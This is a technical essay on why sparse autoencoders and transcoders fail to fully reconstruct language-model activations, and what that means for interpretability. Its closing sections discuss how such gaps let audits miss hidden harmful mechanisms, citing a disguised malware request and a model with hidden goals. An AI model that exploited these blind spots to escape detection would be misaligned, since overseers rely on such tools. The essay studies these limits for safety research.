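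Michaud and colleagues also measured how often Gemma Scope's latents activate. Between the 100th and the 10,000th most frequent latent, the frequency fell with an exponent of 0.74 in one SAE and 0.57 in another. They infer an $\alpha$ of 0.5 to 0.7. But in their formula the exponent is $1+\alpha$, which would make $\alpha$ negative over this range. The rarer latents would then matter more in total than the common ones, and widening the dictionary would help even less than in the Zipf's law calculation for Claude 3 Sonnet. Both interpretations are uncertain, however, because latents may not correspond one-to-one with features.

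The decline in linear error supports the rare-concept explanation, as does the absence of some London boroughs from Sonnet's dictionary. SAEs trained on narrower text provide another test because they have fewer concepts to learn. *Resurrecting the Salmon* applied the same regressions to SAEs trained on clinical text for Gemma 2 9B. Their errors were smaller and less linearly predictable than those of Gemma Scope's SAEs. Both results would be expected if the clinical SAEs had learned more of the concepts in their domain and their remaining errors were mainly of another kind.

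The explanation could also account for why Gao and colleagues found worse scaling exponents for larger models, if those models spread their knowledge over more rare concepts. But nobody appears to have measured $\alpha$ across model sizes.

The strongest objection to the idea that missing concepts cause most of the error is that the same tokens remain difficult to reconstruct. If the idea were right, learning a missing concept should greatly reduce the error on tokens where it occurs and leave other tokens unchanged. Instead, errors mostly shrink by a similar proportion across tokens. The same pattern might appear if every token contained many rare concepts, but then $k$, the number of latents that can be active on a token, could become the limit.

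### Dense and noisy components

Noise is hard for an SAE because it has no recurring directions to learn. With $k$ active latents out of $n$, an SAE can choose from fewer than $n^k$ combinations, and each combination spans a $k$-dimensional subspace. The chance that a random vector in $d$ dimensions has a relative squared error below $\varepsilon$ for a given subspace is roughly $\varepsilon^{(d-k)/2}$ when $\varepsilon$ is small. For at least one combination to fit, $n^k \varepsilon^{(d-k)/2}$ must be about 1, so the error can fall no faster than about

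$$\varepsilon \sim n^{-2k/(d-k)}.$$

With 32 active latents and 768 dimensions, the exponent is at best 0.087. The SAEs that Gao and colleagues trained on such noise reached an exponent of 0.04. With 4,096 dimensions and the same number of active latents, the exponent is at best 0.016, so making the dictionary ten times as wide would remove only about 4% of the error. If larger models have longer activation vectors with the same proportion of noise, their SAEs will therefore reconstruct activations less accurately at a fixed $k$.

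The evidence for a dense component in language models is indirect. Engels and colleagues fitted a power law plus a constant to total FVU at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and the constant was higher than the horizontal line they fitted to nonlinear error. The difference would be linear error that remains at any SAE width, which in their model is the dense component. Because both values are extrapolated, a small change in either fit could alter the difference a lot.

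Dense latents are not necessarily meaningless, although many researchers had suspected they were accidents of training. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied latents that activate on more than 10% of tokens. They trained an SAE at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the activations, and trained a new SAE on the rest. The new SAE had far fewer dense latents. Removing the subspace of an equal number of ordinary latents did not have this effect, so the dense latents seem to reflect something in the model.

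Many of the dense latents come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. A latent's activation can't be negative, so the SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be either positive or negative. If such a quantity is always present, it takes up one active latent on almost every token. Ten such quantities would leave an SAE with $k = 32$ only 22 active latents for everything else.

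Sun and colleagues identified what some of these latents represent. Several track the distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or passage. Others raise the scores of next tokens that begin with a particular letter. One pair tracks how uncertain the model's prediction is, and removing that pair's direction lowered the uncertainty.

Some dense latents in the middle layers appear to change meaning from one text to another. One pair seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for its buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another. When Sun and colleagues steered the model along such directions, a language model judged whether the new text matched the expected topic. For the pairs that steered most reliably, the judge was unsure in 2–5% of cases when given examples from the same passage, but in 53–80% when given examples from other passages.

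They explained less than half of the dense latents, and they think some may be noisy mixtures of sparse features. Their results also cover only dense signals that SAEs capture, not what remains in the error. Still, the results weaken the assumption that a dense component must be noise.

If the dense part occupies only a few dimensions, it need not set a minimum reconstruction error. Engels and colleagues suggest giving the SAE a small extra channel for dense information. Delisle and Tan's bypass does this for the single direction of greatest variance.

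### Curved and multidimensional structures

Some concepts vary along a curve instead of a single direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the days of the week form a rough circle. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, also found such structures, which researchers call manifolds, for colours, temperatures and years. When they moved activations along some of these curves, the model's predictions changed smoothly, which suggests that the model uses the shape.

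Curvature does not necessarily set a minimum reconstruction error. For points on a circle, eight evenly spaced latents with only one active at a time give an average squared error of about 5% of the squared radius. With 24 latents, the error is 0.6%. If two latents can be active at once, four are enough to reconstruct the circle exactly, one for each of the positive and negative directions along two axes. An SAE can therefore use either many latents that each cover a small part of the curve or a few that are active in combination.

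Michaud and colleagues worried that an SAE might spend too many latents on covering common curves. Suppose that the loss on each feature falls as $n_i^{-\beta}$. To minimise total loss, every feature should gain equally from one more latent, which gives

$$n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)} \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)} .$$

If $\beta$ is less than $\alpha$, the exponent's magnitude is greater than 1, and the most frequent features keep a fixed share of the latents however wide the dictionary gets. The number of features discovered grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss falls as $N^{-\beta}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, using ten times as many latents would increase the number of features discovered about fivefold. Halving the loss would require about a million times as many latents.

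A single frequently occurring manifold can cause the problem. In a simulation where the most frequent feature was a manifold and every other feature needed one latent, a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

The outcome depends on the structures' shape. On hollow spheres, where every point is equally far from the centre, SAEs kept using more latents, sometimes more than 10,000. But when the distance from the centre varied, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension. Real features vary in strength, so Michaud and colleagues consider this case more realistic and call it probably the strongest argument against their worry.

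They also checked Gemma Scope for clusters of latents with nearly identical directions, which should appear if an SAE uses many latents to cover a curve finely. Few latents had such close neighbours, and in the SAE they examined further, those neighbours were dead. They leave open whether real SAEs waste latents on covering curves.

Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs of five designs on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and analysed those that explained more than 85% of the variance. These SAEs needed many more latents to reconstruct a curved concept than the concept had dimensions. Individual latents covered short stretches of a curve or, for calendar years, activated on years with the same last digit.

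But their results don't show that curves cause much of the reconstruction error. An SAE that reconstructs well must preserve the shape, even if it breaks the shape into pieces that are hard to interpret. In these cases, the SAEs lose a simple description of the concept. Neither paper measures whether curved structures are more common or more complicated in larger models.

### Encoders that choose the wrong latents

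An encoder that selects latents poorly would produce introduced error even with a perfect dictionary. To test this, Engels and colleagues kept the directions of Gemma Scope's SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a step-by-step search related to matching pursuit. For each token, the search used as many latents as the original encoder had used.

Total FVU fell by 3–5%, but the nonlinear error barely changed. Engels and colleagues suggest that the search corrected easy linear errors such as shrinkage. If poor encoding were the main source of nonlinear error, a better search should have reduced it noticeably.

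This is good evidence against the simplest version of the encoder explanation, but it doesn't rule out other versions. Gradient pursuit is greedy and can miss the best combination of directions. It also searched a dictionary whose directions were trained with the original encoder. Training with a stronger encoder from the start might produce different directions and a lower error.

Synthetic data show that training alone can cause a large error. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues with 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. The SAEs had the right sparsity and 3,200 latents, enough for one per direction. When all directions were equally frequent, BatchTopK and JumpReLU explained only about 67% of the variance, and just three of the directions had a close match in the dictionary. TopK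 recovered 99.9% of the directions in the same setting, so the activations contained enough information to find them, but the other designs failed to do so.

A second benchmark that Shi and colleagues describe shows why a stronger encoder's lower error may not be an improvement. The benchmark had 16,384 true directions in 768 dimensions, but the dictionaries had only 4,096 latents. Matching-pursuit encoders reconstructed the activations well by exploiting overlaps between the true directions, but recovered the directions themselves poorly. Bricken and colleagues preferred a weak encoder because of a version of this risk.

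### More concepts than active latents

If a token involves 100 concepts and the SAE may use only 64 latents, some information will be lost even with a perfect dictionary and encoder. Widening the dictionary can help by adding latents for common combinations of concepts, but the number of combinations grows very quickly. This explanation fits the finding that nonlinear error stays flat as the dictionary widens and falls as L0 rises, and the modest drop in OpenAI's irreducible term as $k$ rises.

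A limit on the number of active latents could also explain why the same tokens remain difficult, since a token with too many concepts would exceed the limit at every width. But Gemma Scope's SAEs have no strict limit. Their L0 is an average, and they can activate more latents on complicated tokens, so the pattern in those SAEs needs further explanation.

A small $k$ may also affect which latents the SAE learns. Shi and colleagues report that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found in experiments that SAEs with too few active latents merge correlated features, and that those with too many also learn poor mixtures. So adding active latents lowers the error but doesn't necessarily give a better description.

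The main objection to treating a drop in error as evidence that a token has more than $k$ concepts is that more active latents give the SAE more numbers with which to describe any vector, including random noise. Supporting this explanation would require showing that the extra latents correspond to concepts the model uses.

If the shortage of active latents explains why larger models are harder to reconstruct, raising $k$ for the larger model should close the gap. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) allows a rough check, since it reports the errors of SAEs with 8,192 latents on several models' representations of COCO, a dataset of captioned images. The table gives the errors for two pairs of text models on the captions.

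| Model | $k = 32$ | $k = 64$ | $k = 128$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.277 | 0.234 | 0.201 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.280 | 0.242 | 0.215 |
| F2LLM 1.7B | 0.263 | 0.241 | 0.226 |
| F2LLM 4B | 0.304 | 0.285 | 0.274 |

At the same $k$, the larger Gemma model has slightly higher errors. But $k = 64$ in the 4B model gives about as many active latents per dimension as $k = 32$ in the 1B model, and at those settings the larger model has the lower error, 0.242 compared with 0.277, even though its dictionary has fewer than half as many latents per dimension. In the F2LLM pair, the 4B model with 128 active latents still has a higher error than the 1.7B model with 32. Captions are short and cover a narrow range of subjects, so results from either pair may not carry over well to ordinary text, but a fixed $k$ can't fully explain the larger F2LLM model's higher error.

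## What happens when reconstructions replace the model's activations

Some of the missing variance could be harmless, if it lies in directions that don't affect the language model's output. The added loss gives some idea of the harm, but it is hard to judge on its own, so it helps to compare it with the loss added by other errors of the same size.

### Reconstruction errors and random errors

Wes Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, made this comparison on GPT-2 small. He used Joseph Bloom's SAEs for the residual stream, which have about 24,600 latents each, and 2 million tokens of text in passages of 128. At one layer at a time, he replaced every activation $x$ with its reconstruction $\hat{x}$. He then repeated the run with a random vector $x'$ at the same distance from $x$:

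$$\|x - x'\| = \|x - \hat{x}\| .$$

The reconstructions changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random vectors did, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and raised the loss two to four times as much. For SAEs on the attention layers' outputs, the KL divergence was only 0.9 to 1.7 times as large as with the random vectors.

Shrinkage did not explain the gap. When Gurnee rescaled the original activation to the reconstruction's length, the model's predictions barely changed. The gap also did not depend on errors building up from token to token, since it remained when he replaced only one token's activation.

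The results vary widely around these averages, however. For individual tokens, Gurnee compared the reconstruction with 500 random vectors. Many reconstructions did about as much damage as the random vectors, and many others did far more. Tokens with a large gap between the two at one layer tended to have a large gap at other layers too, but the gap was no larger for rare tokens than for common ones.

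Gurnee suspected that his random vectors might be an unfair baseline. Suppose that activations have 1,000 dimensions but occupy only 500 of them, and that the model mostly ignores the rest. About half of a random error's squared length would then fall in the ignored dimensions, while an SAE's error would lie mostly in the occupied ones.

The approximation $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{\top}Fe$ for the KL divergence caused by a small error $e$ shows the size of this effect. For random errors of squared length $\varepsilon^2$ that are equally likely to point in any direction, the average is

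$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{tr}(F)}{d},$$

where $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For errors that vary in the same directions as the activations, whose covariance matrix is $\Sigma$, it is

$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{tr}(F\Sigma)}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)} .$$

If the model is equally sensitive to all 500 occupied dimensions, and the activations vary equally along them, the second value is exactly twice the first. A ratio of two could therefore arise even if the SAE's errors were not unusual.

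One commenter on Gurnee's post thought the result might be a good sign. The commenter argued that a random vector is almost perpendicular to every direction that later layers read, so the model can filter it out as noise. An SAE that has learned the right directions makes its errors along those directions, where they do more harm. Gurnee replied that reconstructions should then be consistently worse than random vectors, which didn't fit the variation he had found.

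### A better baseline

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024) moved activations in GPT-2 small towards either another real activation or a random vector drawn from a distribution with the same mean and covariance. The model's predictions changed sooner when the target was a real activation. Heimersheim and Mendel also found that real activations sit on plateaus, where small random changes have little effect. In one example, the predictions barely changed until the activation had turned by about 40 degrees.

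Heimersheim and Mendel did not test SAE errors, and a later study found a flaw in their comparison. The direction from an activation $x$ to another activation $x_1$ is $x_1 - x$, so moving $x$ in that direction partly erases it as well as adding some of $x_1$.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, therefore used the difference between two unrelated activations, $x_1 - x_2$. In one version both activations were real, and in another both were random vectors with matching mean and covariance. The two versions had similar effects, which suggests that most of the earlier difference between real and random targets came from the $-x$ term. Heimersheim added a note to the earlier post saying he had become less confident in its result.

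Against this baseline, the reconstruction errors no longer looked unusual on average. At layer 6, errors from SAEs with different L0 values changed the predictions about as much as the new random errors did. The match was less consistent at other layers, and Lee and Heimersheim say that questions remain about why. Engels and colleagues say the effect disappears in the two follow-up studies, which is a little too strong because the first study didn't measure it and the second found considerable variation between layers.

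Even if the effect disappeared, the errors would still matter. The difference between two activations consists largely of things the model represents, such as the presence of one text's subject and the absence of another's. If an SAE error does as much damage as such a difference of the same length, it is not just noise with no effect on the model's output. Even nonlinear error raises the loss in proportion to its size, so a larger error in a larger model would make that model's predictions worse.

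None of the three studies of random baselines varied the size of the model. GPT-2 small may also be unusual. Gurnee notes that it uses about 20 dimensions just to encode token position, which could take up about 20 active latents on every token.

The link between the size of an error and its damage also depends on how the SAE was trained. Lee and Heimersheim tested end-to-end SAEs, which Dan Braun and others proposed training on the model's predictions. When they moved activations along these SAEs' errors, the predictions changed little at first, then sharply beyond a distance of about 50. The average distance between two activations was 82. The model can also work differently even when its predictions barely change, since with the plain version of end-to-end training it may reach the right predictions by a different path through the later layers.

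*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial activations by combining latents. These were more realistic when they imitated the statistical and geometric properties of real combinations, but they still lacked the plateaus that surround real activations. How latents combine on a token therefore seems to carry information that a list of plausible latents does not.

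### From one layer to many

All of these tests used reconstructions at one layer at a time and left the other layers intact. Even with a single SAE, GPT-4 performed like a model trained with a tenth of its compute, and a complete explanation of a model would have to cover every layer. EleutherAI's *Generating text using NL to simulate activations* describes the ideal as rewriting the whole model in terms of interpretable features and operations, and names imperfect reconstruction as an obstacle.

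The errors compound because each layer receives the errors of the layers before it. Let $\delta_\ell$ be the difference between the altered model's activation and the original one at layer $\ell$. For small differences,

$$\delta_{\ell+1} \approx J_\ell\,\delta_\ell + e_{\ell+1},$$

where the matrix $J_\ell$ describes how the layer passes on the difference and $e_{\ell+1}$ is the new error. If layers neither amplify nor shrink the difference, and the new errors are unrelated to each other, 17 layers produce 17 times the squared error of one. If each layer also increases the squared difference by 20%, the total is about 106 times the error of one layer. Plateaus might help by damping small differences, but they would not protect the model once the differences became large.

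The new errors can also grow, because an SAE trained on original activations has to reconstruct altered ones. Anders and Bloom (2024) tested this on GPT-2 small in *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders*. They replaced the residual stream at one layer with its reconstruction, ran the rest of the model, and applied the later layers' SAEs to the resulting activations. These SAEs usually had higher errors than on unaltered activations, especially at layer 9, and most also used more active latents.

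Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, instead keep a trained SAE fixed and finetune the language model around it. They use low-rank adaptation, which changes a weight matrix $W$ to $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices with few entries. They point out that earlier methods, which used the model's gradients to improve the SAE, took a lot of compute and still left a significant increase in loss.

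Finetuning the model can reduce the added loss without improving the SAE's reconstruction of the original activations. The SAE then explains the finetuned model, and its explanations may not hold for the original if the finetuned model has learned to compensate for information the SAE drops.

### Anthropic's replacement models

Anthropic built replacements that span a whole model. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its latents reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The reconstruction of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

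$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'},$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ contains the values of the latents that read from layer $\ell'$. This allows one latent to do work that would otherwise need a similar latent in each of several layers.

Ameisen and colleagues replace every MLP output in this way, leave the attention layers unchanged, and call the result the replacement model. They trained transcoders for a small 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight commercial model at the time. The table compares the largest transcoder for each.

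| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Latents, all layers together | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average active latents per token | 88 | 235 |
| Normalised reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |
| Training tokens | About 3 billion | About 16 billion |

Haiku's transcoder had three times as many latents, 2.7 times as many active ones and over five times as much training data, but almost twice the error. All three should have reduced the error, so the comparison suggests that Haiku's activations are considerably harder to reconstruct. This agrees with OpenAI's results for the GPT-4 family.

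This still compares only two models. Anthropic has not published how many layers Haiku has, so the number of latents per layer is unknown and might be lower than in the small model. The transcoders were also trained on different text. The small model had only been pretrained, while Haiku's transcoder used a mixture of pretraining and finetuning data. Within each model, larger transcoders had lower errors.

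For the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues also checked how often the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's. With the largest transcoder, the two matched on 50% of test prompts. The researchers had chosen prompts on which the original model was right but less than 80% confident, so the replacement model got half of them wrong. The two would presumably agree more often on ordinary text, which contains many easy tokens.

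To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the reconstruction errors back as constants and fix the attention patterns to the original model's. This local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but only because the added errors make up for everything the transcoder missed. In the resulting graph of causes and effects, the errors appear as "error nodes", which influence other nodes but have no inputs, and which nobody can interpret.

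Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. The completeness score is roughly the share of the important nodes' inputs that does not come from error nodes. The replacement score is stricter and counts only influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt. For one example graph, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. Ordinary transcoders, trained separately for each layer, scored 0.78 and 0.37.

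The gap between the scores also reflects compounding errors. If a share $q$ of the influence avoids error nodes at each step, only $q^n$ does so over $n$ steps. In graphs for a different prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with ordinary transcoders. For those lengths, this crude rule gives $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$ and $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$, which are surprisingly close to the replacement scores. A modest error at each step can therefore make much of a long chain of reasoning untraceable.

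Ameisen and colleagues also typically remove nine tenths of the graph's nodes to make it manageable for people to read, which reduces the behaviour explained by a further 20%.

A local replacement model that exactly matches the original on one prompt may still work differently. Ameisen and colleagues perturbed both models in the same way and compared the resulting changes. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4, and the discrepancies grew significantly over the following layers. Larger transcoders reconstructed the activations more accurately but did slightly worse on this test, so a lower reconstruction error does not guarantee a more faithful account of how the model computes.

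### Performance on tasks

Average loss can also hide damage to a particular ability. Testing the model on tasks while it runs on reconstructions is more direct.

Anders and Bloom replaced GPT-2 small's residual stream activations with sparse autoencoder reconstructions and tested the model on 1,000 questions from Lambada, a benchmark in which the model must supply the last word of a passage. With its original activations, the model answered 26.6% correctly. Replacing the activations at an early layer did little harm, but replacing them at a late layer reduced accuracy noticeably.

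The added loss did not fully predict how many questions the model answered correctly. Reconstructions at layers 10 and 11 gave about the same loss, but the model answered fewer questions correctly with those at layer 11. Reconstruction error and added loss covered about the same range on the questions the model stopped answering correctly as on the rest. The model answered some questions correctly only when it ran on reconstructions. On these questions, the SAE lowered the probability of the right answer, but by less than it lowered the probability of the wrong answer the model had originally favoured.

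Probes test whether particular information survives. A linear probe is a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum $w \cdot x$ of an activation's entries, for example to detect whether a text is harmful. Its score splits exactly into

$$w \cdot x = w \cdot \hat{x} + w \cdot (x - \hat{x}).$$

If the last term carries much of the useful signal, that signal is in the part that the SAE failed to reconstruct. The SAE could then have a low average error and still be a poor tool for finding this concept.

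The information may also be present in the latents but spread across many of them. Because $\hat{x}$ is a weighted sum of the latents' directions, any linear probe on the reconstruction is also a linear probe on the full set of latents, but a probe restricted to a few latents may do much worse. A fair test therefore has to compare probes on raw activations, on reconstructions, and on both small and large sets of latents.

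Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Kantamneni and others in which classifiers that pooled SAE latents over a whole text seemed to have an advantage over classifiers on raw activations. The advantage shrank when the raw-activation classifiers could also combine information from all the tokens. Other researchers had found that SAE classifiers beat classifiers that used only the raw activation at the last token, which is a weaker baseline.

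SAEs can also do worse than simple methods at steering a model towards a behaviour specified in advance. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a benchmark for steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer in a chosen language. Steering with the difference between average raw activations scored 84.5 on a combined measure of language and relevance, while the same method on SAE latents scored 42.3. The two methods worked best at different layers, so reconstruction error may not be the reason for the gap.

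### Whether incomplete coverage matters

How much reconstruction error matters depends on what the SAE is used for. Engels and colleagues start from the ambitious goal of understanding a network from the bottom up, by breaking it down into its variables and the programs that use them. Error that no practical increase in dictionary size removes is a serious concern for that goal. It is also a serious concern for safety, because someone who wants to show that a model has no hidden harmful mechanism needs to know that the SAE would have captured it.

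The errors may also be worst on the unusual prompts that attackers deliberately choose, where safety researchers most need accuracy. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware disguised with odd capitalization and some misspelled words. Haiku refused, but almost all the graph's nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. They expected this because such a prompt is unlike the transcoder's training data.

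Even a change in passage length can increase an SAE's errors. Anders and Bloom tested GPT-2 SAEs trained on 128-token passages. On longer passages, the errors rose steeply after the 128th token, particularly in the early layers. Training on longer text might fix this problem, but an auditor can't train an SAE on every kind of input a model may receive.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) argue for using incomplete tools. They compare their method to a microscope and judge it by what it discovers. They got satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even there they captured a small fraction of the mechanisms. But they present their successes as "existence proofs", which show that a mechanism operates in a certain context, and they don't claim to have found all the others.

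Lindsey and colleagues draw their evidence largely from interventions in the original model. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku answered "Austin", and the graph included latents for Texas as an intermediate step. When they suppressed these latents and activated ones for California, Haiku answered "Sacramento". The transcoder's errors elsewhere can't easily account for a result like this. They also say they can sometimes use their method to find worrying reasoning that isn't evident from the model's answers.

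However, successful interventions are limited evidence. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an edit that produced the expected answer through a pathway the model did not normally use. Ameisen and colleagues note that some of their own tests are nearly certain to succeed, because the direct effect of one latent on another follows from fixed weights. Tests of effects that pass through further steps are more informative.

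The two positions mostly agree about positive findings but differ over what a failed search means. Lindsey and colleagues had trouble interpreting failed searches when they studied how Haiku writes rhyming poems. In about half of the poems they examined, they found latents for the rhyming word that were active before Haiku began the line, which suggests that it was planning ahead. They found no such latents in the other poems, and could not tell whether Haiku wasn't planning or the transcoder lacked latents for the planned words.

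A small calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose that a model has a 10% chance of containing some harmful mechanism, and that a search would find the mechanism, if it exists, with probability $q$. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the mechanism exists is still

$$\frac{0.1\,(1-q)}{0.1\,(1-q)+0.9} .$$

With $q = 0.25$, the risk falls only from 10% to 7.7%. Searching on ten different prompts would reduce it to 0.6%, but only if the searches succeeded or failed independently. If the dictionary has no latent for the concept, all ten may fail, and the risk stays near 7.7%.

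The evidence gives some reason to expect such shared failures. Larger and smaller SAEs reconstruct mostly the same tokens poorly, and Gurnee found that tokens that are hard to reconstruct tend to be hard at several layers. Rare concepts can also be missing from a dictionary. However, none of these studies found a dangerous mechanism that an SAE had missed, and a mechanism that affects behaviour in many situations would probably involve some latents in the dictionary.

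Researchers can measure the detection rate directly only in models whose hidden behaviour they already know. Ameisen and colleagues mention a case study of a model with hidden goals, but one model is not enough to estimate a rate. Researchers would need many such models, with different hidden behaviours and sizes, to learn whether searches become less reliable as the reconstruction error grows.
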